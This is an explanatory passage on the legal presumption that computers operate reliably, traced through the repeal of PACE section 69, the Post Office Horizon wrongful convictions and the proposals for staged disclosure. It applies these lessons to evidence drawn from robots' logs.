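The law was stricter under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which required anybody relying on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record's accuracy. In 1997, the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repeal because it considered the requirement burdensome and because a party often couldn't certify somebody else's computer. Parliament repealed the section in 1999. Courts then returned to an older common-law presumption that mechanical instruments were working properly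 unless there was evidence to the contrary. This presumption suits traffic lights and speedometers fairly well, because many people use them and their faults tend to be visible.

Faults in Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu ran for the Post Office, could produce false shortfalls in the accounts of sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran local branches. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of offences such as theft and false accounting. Courts presumed that the computer had worked correctly. A defendant could in principle challenge this presumption with evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence. Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster in Surrey, repeatedly asked for data on Horizon's errors before her trial in 2010. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

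In a civil case in December 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused discrepancies in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu's staff could change those accounts remotely. In April 2021, the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions, including Misra's. It held that the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon had made the prosecutions an affront to the conscience of the court. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland by statute in May 2024.

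A tamper-evident archive would not have prevented the Post Office Horizon convictions. Fujitsu's witnesses routinely vouched for the integrity of the stored transaction data, but an intact archive also preserves any errors that software bugs introduced. Error reports and records of remote access would have helped the defendants far more. In a dispute over a robot, the equivalent documents would be records of its faults and software changes, and a list of everyone who could alter its data.

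In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice opened a review of the presumption in criminal cases with a public call for evidence. The call closed that April and did not itself change the law. The ministry suggested focusing on evidence that software generates and excluding what a device merely captures or records, such as photographs and breathalyser readings. This distinction is close to the one in the redrafted Rule 707, and it would raise the same difficulty with a robot's log that mixes raw readings and inferences.

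Simply restoring section 69 might produce routine certificates from people who know little about the software. In a 2021 paper, the barrister Paul Marshall and a group of lawyers and computer scientists proposed disclosure in stages. A party relying on a computer system would first hand over its known-error logs, security standards, audits and records of changes. It would have to prove the system's reliability in more detail only if these documents raised doubts. An injured worker could check the crate robot's log much better with these documents than with a certificate that the log was intact. An operator that maintained its robots properly would already have most of them.
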